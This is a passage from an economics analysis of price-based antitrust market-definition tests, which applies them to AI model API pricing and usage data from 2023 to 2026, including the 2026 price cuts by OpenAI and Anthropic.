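He tried the model on the retail prices of six meats in 12 US cities from 1955 to 1977. Rogowsky and Shughart, who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found the results hard to believe. The model placed Baltimore and nearby Washington in the same market only for round steak, but it placed Baltimore and San Francisco in the same market for four of the six meats. Rogowsky and Shughart pointed out that shoppers in Baltimore would be unaffected if San Francisco's shops gave steak away. One regression estimated that hamburger cost $3.89 a pound more in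 Philadelphia than in Baltimore, with a standard error of $2.7 million.

*Why Price Correlations Do Not Define Antitrust Markets* (Baker 1987), another FTC staff paper, shows why the model can be so wrong. If the costs and other influences behind two prices return to normal after a shock, λ will lie between −1 and 1 whether or not the products compete. A λ in that range shows that shocks fade, which is true of many unrelated prices.

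### Forecasts and shared trends

A Granger causality test checks whether past values of one price help forecast another. The analyst first predicts a region's price from its own past prices, then adds past prices from another region. If the prediction improves significantly, the second region's price "Granger causes" the first's (Nieberding 2009, *The Role of Price Tests in Market Definition*). If two products are in the same market, we would expect each price to help predict the other, according to *New Directions in Price Tests for Market Definition* (Zipitría 2010).

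One firm's prices can help predict another's even if the two don't compete. If one baker buys flour every month and another, in a distant town, buys it on a yearly contract, the first baker's prices will help predict the second's. Real competitors can also fail the test if they match each other's prices within days, because last month's price of one may then add nothing to a forecast of the other's.

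Correlation can also mislead when prices are non-stationary. A stationary price keeps returning to the same average. A non-stationary price may not, as when it moves up or down at random each month from its last level. Two such prices can look closely correlated for years even if their movements are unrelated. Haldrup (2003), in *Empirical analysis of price data*, therefore insists that analysts check for stationarity before choosing a test.

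When prices wander, analysts usually test for cointegration. Prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ are cointegrated if each wanders but some combination of them, *p*₁ − β*p*₂, is stationary. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates β by regressing one price on the other, then tests whether the residual keeps returning to its average. An error-correction model estimates how quickly each price moves to restore the relationship after a disturbance.

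The method extends to more than two products. If *q* prices have *r* cointegrating relationships, *q* − *r* independent trends drive them all. Zipitría reports that Haldrup requires a single trend for a single market, so three products would need two relationships, but that other economists accept one. Benson, Faminow and colleagues used cointegration to examine whether pork producers in different parts of North America sold in one market.

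Forni's test is simpler. It checks whether the logarithm of the ratio of two prices is stationary, using two standard procedures. The null hypothesis of the augmented Dickey-Fuller test is that the log ratio is not stationary, while that of the KPSS test is that it is. If neither test rejects its null hypothesis, there is probably too little data to decide. Forni applied the method to milk prices in different parts of Italy.

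He argues that if two products are in the same market, their relative price must be stationary. Even if he is right, a stationary relative price does not prove that two products are in the same market.

### Two monopolists with no customers in common

Suppose company A is the only seller of a heart drug and company B is the only seller of an industrial coating. Both are made from the same chemical, which costs *c* per unit and is their only cost. No customer would replace one product with the other.

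The own-price elasticity is always 2 for the drug and 3 for the coating. The formula for a monopolist's margin, (*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/*e*, gives *p* = *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1), so A charges 2*c* and B charges 1.5*c*. The chemical then becomes cheaper.

| Cost of the chemical | Price of the drug (A) | Price of the coating (B) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 1.33 |
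| 6 | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |

The prices of a heart drug and an industrial coating have a correlation of exactly 1, in levels and in changes. Their ratio is constant, so it is stationary. The gap between them falls from 10 to 6 to 3, which gives a λ of 0.75 in Horowitz's model. All three methods therefore place the two products in the same market.

Both prices have also fallen by 70 percent. This isn't evidence of fierce competition, because A's margin is still half its price and B's is still a third. If A doubled its price, B would gain no customers.

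A shared influence on demand can have the same effect as a shared cost. In one of Baker's examples, changes in interest rates move the prices of cars and trucks together because buyers borrow to pay for both. In another, the prices of shoes and cars rise together as people's incomes grow.

### Why the tests miss market power

Baker's general argument can be put in two equations. Suppose each price depends on a shared influence *R* and on influences of its own, *u*, which are unrelated to *R* and to each other:

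*p*₁ = *a*₀ + *a*₁*R* + *u*₁

*p*₂ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *u*₂

The correlation between the prices is then

*a*₁*b*₁Var(*R*) / √{[*a*₁²Var(*R*) + Var(*u*₁)] × [*b*₁²Var(*R*) + Var(*u*₂)]}

where Var means variance. If *R* changes a lot and both prices rise with it, the correlation approaches 1. If *R* hardly changes, the correlation approaches 0. The result depends on what happened to vary during the period, and either extreme can occur whether or not customers would switch.

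Gregory Werden and Luke Froeb argued more broadly against price tests in 1993. They said the forces that determine the results of these tests differ from those that create market power. Market power depends on own-price and cross-price elasticities, and a test cannot measure either without sales data.

The tests can mislead even when arbitrage is real. Baker considers a car maker that is already producing all it can. Its price rises with its competitors' prices, so the correlation is perfect. But it has no cars to sell to its competitors' customers, so it doesn't stop those competitors from raising prices. Conversely, a company that would enter the market if prices rose may be a strong constraint, but it has no price to correlate.

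Baker recommends estimating the demand a group of sellers would face if they acted together, after allowing for how everyone else would react. This requires a cost that affects only that group. Brewers, for instance, use hops and other drinks companies do not. If hops become more expensive and brewers can pass on the increase, brewers as a group could also raise prices profitably. If they have to absorb it, drinkers must have good alternatives to beer. A rise in wages would not help, because it affects almost every company. The method also needs sales data to check that the cost mattered to brewers.

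### Competitors whose prices move separately

Price tests can also separate products that belong in the same market. If Chevrolet's costs rise and Ford's do not, their relative price may change even though many buyers compare the two. Baker points out that a correlation test could then put them in separate markets, although the two companies could raise prices substantially by colluding.

A numerical example shows how large this error can be. Take again the two competing firms that each sell 50 units, minus their own price, plus half their rival's price. Each firm's best price is 25, plus a quarter of its rival's price, plus half its own unit cost. Solving the two equations together shows that a firm's price rises by 8/15 of any increase in its own cost and by 2/15 of any increase in its rival's. If the two costs vary independently and by similar amounts, the correlation between the prices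 is

(2 × 8 × 2) / (8² + 2²) = 0.47

The drug and the coating, which share no customers, had a correlation of 1.

This example also illustrates Werden and Froeb's point. If the 50 in each firm's demand is replaced with 100 and average costs stay at 20, the typical price rises from about 47 to 80, and each firm's own-price elasticity falls from 1.75 to 1.33. The correlation is still 0.47, so even when it correctly indicates that two firms compete, it doesn't show whether they charge a little over twice their cost or four times their cost.

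Rogowsky and Shughart describe a related problem with two firms that both compete with a third. If one has constant costs and the other's costs rise as it produces more, they will respond differently when the third changes its price, and their price ratio will shift because they are competing. In the extreme case, one product's price does not move at all, as may have happened with glassine. Frequent changes in quality and contracts renegotiated at different times can also hide a close relationship.

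More advanced tests do not necessarily help. Zipitría describes a 2008 experiment in which Patrick Coe and David Krause ran price tests on simulated data, with up to 260 observations. Only simple correlation identified markets correctly, partly because tests of stationarity and cointegration are weak in small samples. *Limits and Uses of Price Tests for Market Definition* (2011) replies that critics overlook newer versions of the tests that work better with few observations. These versions would reduce statistical error but would still place the drug and the coating in the same market.

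### Price leadership and collusion

Sellers also move their prices together when one leads and the others follow, as Sylvania followed du Pont, or when they have agreed on prices. Rogowsky and Shughart cite the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, who noted that collusion could equalise prices in two places where high transport costs would let prices diverge if the companies competed. An analyst would see the uniform prices and wrongly infer arbitrage.

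Zipitría suggests that cointegration can reveal which of two sellers leads on price. In the error-correction model, each price has a coefficient that measures how strongly it adjusts when the two prices drift from their usual relationship. If one coefficient is zero, that seller's price doesn't respond to the drift, and the other seller's price does all the adjusting. Zipitría interprets this to mean that the leader constrains the follower but not the reverse, so the leader's product should be treated as its own market when assessing the leader's market power. This would catch some cases of the Cellophane fallacy. Zipitría applied the idea to beer and wine in Uruguay, where one company had 96 percent of beer sales, and concluded that either beer was a separate market or the brewer set prices in a wider one.

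The inference may be wrong. A leader may change its price first because it learns about cost changes before anyone else. It may also have chosen its usual price because customers would leave if it charged more. If its rivals never change their prices first, the data will contain no example of the leader reacting to them, even if the risk of losing customers limits what it charges.

### Bottled water in France

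*Case No IV/M.190* (1992) is the European Commission's decision on Nestlé's bid for Perrier. Nestlé argued that bottled water competed with soft drinks in one market for refreshing non-alcoholic drinks. The Commission compared manufacturers' inflation-adjusted list prices over five years. Correlations between brands of water ranged from 0.85 to 1, while those between waters and soft drinks were mostly negative or very low. The Commission concluded that bottled water from natural sources was a separate market.

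The highest correlation was 1, between Hépar and Vittel, but Nestlé owned both brands, so it is not evidence about competition between companies. The low correlations were more useful. BSN sold an orange drink as well as several waters, and even its prices for the two kinds of drink were not significantly correlated.

The Commission had stronger evidence than correlations. Soft drinks cost two to three times as much as water. Their real prices had been falling since 1987, while the prices and sales of the main mineral waters had risen. If many people had regarded soft drinks as a substitute, the water companies would have struggled to raise prices.

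When the Commission assessed competition among the water companies, it treated their parallel prices as a sign of weak competition. Nestlé, Perrier and BSN held 82 percent of the French market by value. Whenever one raised its prices, the others followed, and none cut prices during the period. Perrier usually seemed to lead. All three published their list prices and received one another's monthly sales figures for each brand. The Commission concluded from their margins, and from the much lower price of local spring water, that their prices were probably already above the competitive level.

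The Commission did not apply price evidence consistently. The price gap between mineral waters and local spring waters was wide and growing, which would probably have counted against a shared market in a test like Forni's. The Commission still included the spring waters in the market, then found that they constrained the three large companies too weakly. It based this finding on brands, transport costs and customer loyalty, none of which appears in a price series.

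### Removing common costs

Competition agencies still use these methods. The International Competition Network's *Economic Analysis for Newer Agencies* (2018), a training course, lists price correlation among the most important and useful techniques. Haldrup accepts Werden and Froeb's proof that a high correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two areas to form an antitrust market. He defends price tests because prices are often available, whereas methods that estimate demand, which he considers better, usually need more data than anyone has. He admits he doesn't know how often price tests go wrong in practice. *Limits and Uses of Price Tests for Market Definition*, which applies several of them to a South African dairy investigation, recommends them for exploring a market rather than for confirming its boundaries.

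Even for exploration, analysts have to account for common costs. Hoehn and colleagues say the usual method is to regress each price on the shared cost and correlate the residuals, the parts of each price that the cost does not explain. Analysts can remove seasonal patterns and general trends the same way. There is no fixed threshold for a high correlation, so Haldrup suggests comparing the result with the correlations for pairs of products that clearly do, or clearly do not, share a market.

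With this correction, the test can distinguish competing products from products that only share an input. Suppose the drug and the coating also have packaging costs, which vary independently. Once the analyst removes the effect of the chemical, only the effects of packaging remain, and the correlation drops to about zero. If the two competing firms in the earlier example also shared an input, removing its effect would leave their correlation at 0.47.

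It can do so only if each seller's costs sometimes change independently. In the original example, the chemical explains every movement in both prices. The correlation that remains after removing its effect is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c*r*₂c) / √[(1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²)]

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two prices, and *r*₁c and *r*₂c are their correlations with the cost. All three equal 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The data contain no information about whether the products compete.

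Often the analyst cannot observe the shared cost, such as the computing cost of an AI model, and removes a smooth time trend from the prices instead. If the cost falls in sudden steps, the steps remain in both prices and look like competition. Subtracting the average of the two prices in each month removes all their shared movement, including any that competition causes. The residuals then have a correlation of −1, whatever the relationship between the sellers.

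No correction for costs removes the effect of price leadership. If one seller copies every change its rival makes, including changes that reflect only the rival's costs, the correlation stays at 1 whether or not the two compete on price.

Price data are most informative when the analyst knows why a price changed. Nieberding, who worked for the merging companies in the chemicals case Blackstone/Acetex, describes how the European Commission used unexpected plant shutdowns to study how far the market extended. The shutdowns cut supply in one region without directly affecting producers' costs elsewhere. From this and other analyses, the Commission concluded that the market included at least Europe and North America.

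## How AI model prices moved from 2023 to 2026

Price tests work only when prices change, and until 2026 the developers of closed models seldom changed theirs. Demirer and colleagues collected the prices of several hundred models on OpenRouter, starting in July 2023. In a typical week, 1.8 percent of closed models had a new price, compared with 5.5 percent of open-weight models, counting each host's price separately. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9 and 10.5 percent. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and their successors often cost about the same. For example, Anthropic charged nearly identical prices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet.

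Demirer and colleagues also tracked the lowest price of any model with a given benchmark score. For models as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, that price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, apparently because customers kept choosing better models.

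Developers sometimes changed prices sharply when they launched a new model. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line by two thirds, from $15 for input and $75 for output to $5 and $25, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*. OpenAI doubled its API prices in April 2026, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026).

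### Too few changes for a correlation test

If 0.9 percent of prices change each week, a price lasts about 111 weeks on average. Few models stay popular for that long. An analyst who compares two closed models over a year will often find that at least one price never changed, which makes the correlation between their price changes undefined.

Suppose instead that each developer cuts its price once during the year. If both cuts fall in the same week, the weekly price changes have a correlation of 1. If they fall a week apart, the correlation is −1/51, or about −0.02. The correlation also depends on how often the analyst records prices, because two cuts made a week apart may fall in the same month, and the monthly price changes would then have a correlation of 1.

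An analyst could observe more price changes by treating each new model as a continuation of the last, for example by joining the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol into one series. But the new model may be better or worse, so the series would mix changes in price with changes in quality.

Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of closed models charge almost exactly what the developer charges, so adding more sellers of a closed model doesn't lower its price. For example, Amazon matched OpenAI's 30 July 2026 price cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

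### A possible turn to competition in 2024

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. He compiled list prices going back to 2020 and fitted an exponential trend to 60 of them. He then used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given date fit better than a single trend. He tried many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, 1 May 2024 (*F* = 5.74, *p* = 0.005).

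That *p*-value would be correct if Du had chosen the date in advance. Trying many dates and keeping the best one produces a high *F* by chance more often, so statisticians use a stricter threshold. For a break in two coefficients, with dates near either end of the sample excluded, *F* has to exceed about 5.86 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and Du's result falls just short. A break on 1 July 2024 fits almost as well, with an *F* of 5.29. Only 16 of the 60 prices come from before May.

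The mix of models also changed. Later prices include many small, cheap models as well as expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This shift alone could have changed the average price trend, even if prices for comparable models fell no faster than before.

Even if the break is real, its cause is unclear, because Du has no separate data on what the models cost to run. His productivity index can't support either technology or competition as the explanation. It uses a model's price as its input, so a developer that cut its profit margin would appear to have made a technical advance. The index attributes nearly all of the improvement during 2024 to technology, because the best available combination of price and quality improved by a factor of 4.13 while other models hardly caught up with it. This result seems to contradict Du's account of a shift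 to competition, but smaller profit margins could also have produced it.

Du finds that prices clearly declined among cheap and mid-priced models but showed almost no trend among flagships. This difference arises partly because he defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price falls below that leaves the group.

He also argues that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, because DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1, about 27 times as much. But Du also reports that DeepSeek's design uses only 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computing per token by a factor of 18. Lower costs might explain much of the price difference.

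The dates he lists are more suggestive than his test. DeepSeek launched V2 at $0.14 in May 2024, the same month OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. Two months later OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at $0.15, one cent more than V2. That looks like a response to DeepSeek, though a single near-match could be a coincidence.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI's price increase in April 2026 brought GPT-5.5 to $5 for input and $30 for output, close to what Anthropic charged for Opus. OpenAI began to reverse the increase on 26 June, when it previewed the GPT-5.6 models Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price.

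The table shows the prices that followed, in dollars per million tokens. Most of the dates come from Woolf. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* confirms the prices of all three GPT-6 models then on sale. Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Anthropic's rates for Opus and for Fable, the company's most expensive line.

| Date | Developer | Change | Input | Output | Cached input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
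| 30 July | OpenAI | Cut to GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 → 0.20 | 6.00 → 1.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | OpenAI, Woolf |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cut to GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 → 2.00 | 15.00 → 12.00 | 0.25 → 0.20 | OpenAI, Willison |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Sonnet 5 launch price becomes permanent | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Woolf, Franzen |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Three-month discount on GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 → 4.00 | 30.00 → 20.00 | 0.50 → 0.40 | Woolf |
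| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 → 0.25 | Woolf, Vonk |
| 3 September | OpenAI | New flagship, GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | OpenAI |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | 5.00 → 4.00 | 25.00 → 20.00 | 0.50 → 0.20 | Vonk |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 → 2.00 | 20.00 → 10.00 | 0.40 → 0.20 | Franzen, Woolf |
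| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna follows GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.01 | Franzen, OpenAI |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 → 0.10 | OpenAI |

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which it sells for $8 and $40, a fifth less than Fable 5.1.

Other developers' prices did not all move the same way. When Franzen listed them on 22 September, Google was selling two of its cheaper models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, for $0.75 and $3.75, with both prices due to double on 1 January 2027. Meta charged the same for three successive versions of Muse Spark.

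DeepSeek's cheapest line became more expensive. In April, V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, according to Woolf. By September, V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60, and both prices doubled at peak hours. GPT-6 Luna was then cheaper than V4.1-Flash, its best-known open-weight competitor.

### What to count as the price

In September OpenAI's Astra had the same input and output prices as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but its cached input cost four times as much. An AI agent might read 1 million tokens from the cache, add 50,000 new tokens to it and write 20,000 tokens of output. With text added to the cache billed at 1.25 times the input rate, that job would cost $1.88 with Fable 5.1 and $2.63 with Astra, or 40 percent more.

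The next table applies the same hypothetical job to four price changes.

| Change | Input price | Cost of the job | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | unchanged | $2.63 → $1.88 | −29% |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | −20% | $1.31 → $0.85 | −35% |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | unchanged | $0.53 → $0.43 | −19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) to GPT-6.1 Sol | −60% | $1.41 → $0.43 | −70% |

A customer's bill can also fall even if rates stay the same. OpenAI said that more of a customer's input to GPT-6 Sol and Luna would come from the cache by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). If the cached share of Sol's input rose from 80 to 90 percent, the average input price would drop from 56 cents to 38 cents, excluding any charge for storing text in the cache.

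The comparisons so far hold the number of tokens fixed, but models differ in how many they use for the same task. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Anthropic's list prices therefore did not show the increase.

By contrast, Anthropic's figure of a 40 percent saving for Opus 5.5 includes the effect of using fewer tokens, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. In the example above, the new rates save 35 percent, so the model would need to use about 7 percent fewer tokens to reach 40 percent. The saving also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the saving holds at the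 default setting, but that the model costs more than its predecessor at the maximum.

Comparisons between rivals vary even more. GPT-6 Sol's token rates are 40 percent of Opus 5's. Its cost per task was also 40 percent of Opus 5's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but only 9 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. These figures come from OpenAI, which sometimes compared the models at different effort settings. Even so, they suggest that two models can be close in price for one kind of work and far apart for another.

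The last unit is the price of a fixed level of quality. Anthropic charged $10 for input to Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Three weeks later it charged $4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic says performs as well on most work. OpenAI launched Astra at $10 on 3 September and offered what it called near-Astra intelligence for $2 on 29 September. Both flagships kept the same list price all month, but the price of roughly the same performance fell by 60 percent at Anthropic and 80 percent at OpenAI.

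A model's quality can also fall with its price. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that an independent test found GPT-6 Sol about as capable as its predecessor and GPT-6 Luna less capable than its own. Luna's halved input price therefore overstates the gain to customers. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a "dud" and thought the model that replaced it a week later was much better.

A test for co-movement would give a different result for each of these series. The flagships' input prices did not change from June to October, so a test on them would have no price changes to compare. A constant-quality series would show steep price falls at both companies within the same month.

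### Five explanations for the cuts

Mutual constraint is only one possible cause of the 2026 cuts. Both developers may have passed on lower costs or reacted to open-weight models. Either might have wanted more customers before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November. One might also have matched the other's cuts without trying to take its customers. These explanations differ on when prices should fall, by how much and for which models.

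| Explanation | When prices change | By how much | For which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual constraint | Soon after a rival's cut or launch | Enough to match the rival's offer | Those that compete with the rival's |
| Lower serving costs at both firms | When computing improves | About as much as costs fell, or less | All that use the improved systems |
| Open-weight pressure | After a strong open-weight release | Towards the open-weight price | Mainly cheap ones |
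| Bid for customers before a listing | In the months before the listing | By more than costs fell, perhaps temporarily | Those that attract many new customers |
| Price leadership | After the leader moves, up or down | To the leader's level | Any that the leader has repriced |

#### The size of the cuts

Lower costs probably explain part of every price cut. Willison quotes OpenAI's engineers on how GPT-5.6 Sol found computing work that they could skip, prepare in advance or run in parallel. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5. These savings came from each company's own software and models, whereas a drop in chip prices would have reduced both companies' costs at once.

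The July price cuts don't match the cost saving OpenAI described. It said that rewriting part of its software had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. It cut Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent, and left Sol's unchanged.

A 20 percent cost saving alone cannot account for the cut in Luna's price from $1 to 20 cents. If Luna's cost also fell by 20 percent and the new price still covers it, the cost before the saving was at most 25 cents, and at least three quarters of the launch price was margin. Alternatively, other improvements may have made Luna far cheaper to run, or OpenAI may now be selling it at a loss.

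Between June and the end of September, OpenAI's input prices fell by 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Sol. Anthropic's fell by 20 percent for Opus and not at all for Fable. Cuts were deepest where cheap open-weight models offered an alternative, as we would expect if those models were pushing prices down. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* interpreted the July cut this way, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese models had pressured both companies to justify their prices.

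The timing fits less well with the idea that open-weight models limited what OpenAI could charge. DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash for two months when OpenAI announced Luna in June at seven times V4 Flash's input price and 21 times its output price. OpenAI may have learned from weak early sales that this was too high, since Axios notes that the cut came only three weeks after launch, when such cuts often take months. In September OpenAI halved Luna's input price again, although DeepSeek had raised its own prices by then. Other cheap models remained on sale, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output.

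Fable and Astra had no comparable open-weight rival, and their input and output prices stayed the same until Anthropic's November cut. Their developers may have faced higher costs. But we would also expect stable prices at the top of the market if a few firms had market power there and lost it only where others could copy their models.

#### The order of announcements

From 30 July to 29 September, the announcements came from OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenAI, counting a company's same-day changes as one announcement. The announcing company switched six times out of a possible seven. If each announcement were equally likely to come from either company, there would be at least six switches about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a back-and-forth, because the list leaves out other launches and Woolf compiled it after noticing the pattern.

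On 22 September OpenAI launched its models 90 minutes after Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). This timing is weak evidence that OpenAI cut its prices in response to Anthropic's launch, because OpenAI could hardly have decided on a 50 percent cut and prepared two launches in 90 minutes. Its announcement also compared GPT-6 Sol with Opus 5, the model Anthropic had just replaced. OpenAI may have chosen the day because it expected Anthropic to launch, but it probably set the price earlier.

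Sonnet 5's pricing is better evidence of constraint. Anthropic introduced the model on 30 June at a temporary $2 and $10 and planned to charge more later. A month later, OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its mid-range model, to $2 and $12. Eleven days after that, Anthropic dropped the planned increase. It presumably concluded that it would lose too many customers at a higher price, to Terra or something else. Sonnet's mixed reviews may also have mattered.

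Anthropic's decision suggests something stopped it from charging more than $2. But as in the Cellophane case, we can't tell from this whether $2 was a competitive price.

#### Prices that match exactly

OpenAI and Anthropic run different models at different costs, so passing on savings would rarely bring them to the same price. Yet they repeatedly set the same prices. OpenAI priced Astra at $10 and $50, which Anthropic had charged for Fable since June, and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic, in turn, priced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, the same as OpenAI's discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, Anthropic had not yet released Haiku 5.5 when OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at 10 and 50 cents. Anthropic later charged the same for Haiku 5.5, at least for shorter prompts.

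OpenAI's and Anthropic's price structures also converged. In June OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input, while Anthropic charged five times as much. From 21 August OpenAI used Anthropic's ratio for each model it repriced or launched. For cached text, OpenAI had charged 10 percent of the input rate. One week after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a 5 percent rate, OpenAI adopted 5 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol without changing that model's input or output rates.

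Some identical prices may only reflect a preference for round numbers. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both cost $2 for input and $6 for output, and three Chinese developers offered models at $0.30 and $1.20. The shared ratios of output to input price are harder to dismiss as coincidence, because OpenAI changed its own practice each time. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have a higher ratio, so similarly capable models may end up with similar ratios.

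The matching prices suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic look at each other's price lists before setting their own but, as with du Pont and Sylvania, don't show how hard the two companies compete.

No single company led throughout. Anthropic moved first for flagships and $2 models, and OpenAI moved first for $4 and 10-cent models. This does not rule out firms taking turns as leader.

Both companies undercut their own flagships within weeks, which is the strongest evidence against a shared effort to keep prices high. A firm that wanted to protect a $10 price would have little reason to sell nearly the same performance for $2 or $4, except perhaps to separate customers who insist on the best model from those who watch their spending. But businesses offered both models would presumably keep the flagship only for work where the difference in performance mattered.

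#### Buying customers before a listing

Companies about to sell shares may accept lower profits in return for faster growth. The timing of Anthropic's price cuts, from August to November, is consistent with this. Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist, told Nolan that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from their models, which such a strategy would also do.

But neither company described its main September cuts as temporary. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent. OpenAI limited its August discount to three months, but launched a cheaper model before the discount ended. Google also offered a temporary low price, and its parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, so a coming listing isn't needed to explain such discounts. To test the explanation properly, we would need to know whether the companies sold below cost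 and whether prices rise once their shares are trading.

#### A price rise as a test

Lower costs alone cannot explain the uneven July price cuts or the matching prices. Competition from open-weight models explains the deep cuts to cheaper models well, but it explains little about why Astra and Fable cost the same. Their matching prices fit both rivalry and price leadership, and falling prices do little to show which is at work because a follower would copy a cut in either case.

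Google's plan to double the price of its Flash models on 1 January 2027 could be more revealing. If it goes ahead and other developers keep their prices low, Google will have to accept whatever sales it loses or reverse the increase, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5 before its increase took effect. If the others raise their prices soon after Google does, without any rise in costs, price leadership becomes more likely. Price lists would show which of these happened, but not how many customers left Google or where they went.

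## What usage and spending data show about switching between models

To learn where a developer's customers would go after a price rise, we need to know what customers use and pay for. OpenRouter, the reseller, publishes how many tokens each model processes on its platform. Ramp, the corporate-card company, reports which AI developers its business customers pay and how their spending changes. Demirer and colleagues combined OpenRouter's figures with private records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

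### The OpenRouter and Azure records

Demirer and colleagues copied OpenRouter's daily token counts from its public web pages. They analysed usage from January 2025 onward because earlier volumes were small. The counts are mostly totals for each model, so they rarely show whether a particular customer switched models.

The Azure records track individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025, but OpenAI's models were the only ones in wide use on Azure during that time. If a firm moved its work from OpenAI to Anthropic, the records would show only a drop in its Azure use.

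Neither source represents the whole economy. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups that build apps, and programming accounted for almost half of their recent use. Azure's customers probably include more large, established companies. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

### Where a new model's users came from

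Demirer and colleagues examined six successful model launches on OpenRouter. For each, they plotted use of the five most popular existing models for about 20 days before and after the launch. If many customers left an existing model for the new one, use of the existing model should have dropped suddenly.

| New model | What happened to existing models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. |
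| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but many customers kept using it. |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear losses. Total use grew. |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Few visible losses, if any. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, but not suddenly at the launch. |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No change in the trends of other leading models. |

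Customers clearly treated successive Sonnet models as close substitutes, but Anthropic sells all of them, so switching between them does not limit what it can charge.

Claude 4 Sonnet gave customers better quality at nearly the same price as the model it replaced. If many users of Google's or OpenAI's models had been close to choosing Claude, some should have switched when it launched.

The launch of Grok Code Fast 1 comes closest in the paper to testing whether a rival's low price draws users away from a model. xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1 heavily, and it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app. Yet use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its previous trend. Many Claude 4 Sonnet users apparently did not consider a free but less capable model a good alternative.

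These charts could miss a lot of switching, because a business may need more than 20 days to test a new model and adjust its software. The method also assumes that nothing else, such as a large new customer joining OpenRouter, affected demand around the launch.

The market was also growing so fast that a developer could lose business to a rival without use of its own models falling. Weekly use of the leading models on OpenRouter rose from 3.23 trillion tokens in August 2025 to 9.89 trillion in February 2026, according to *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). About two thirds of the final week's use was therefore growth since August. If Grok attracted new customers who would otherwise have chosen Claude, Claude's growth might have slowed only slightly.

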